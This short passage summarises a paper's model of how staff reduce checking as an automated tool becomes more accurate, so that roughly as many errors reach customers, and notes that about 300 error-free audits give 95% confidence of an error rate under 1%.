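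A more accurate tool may not reduce the number of errors that reach the customer. In the paper's mathematical model of checking, staff who know the tool's true error rate check less as the tool improves. The work gets faster, but about as many errors get through as before, until the tool is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. A firm needs strong evidence before it stops checking altogether. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of items are wrong, it would have to audit about 300 and find no errors.
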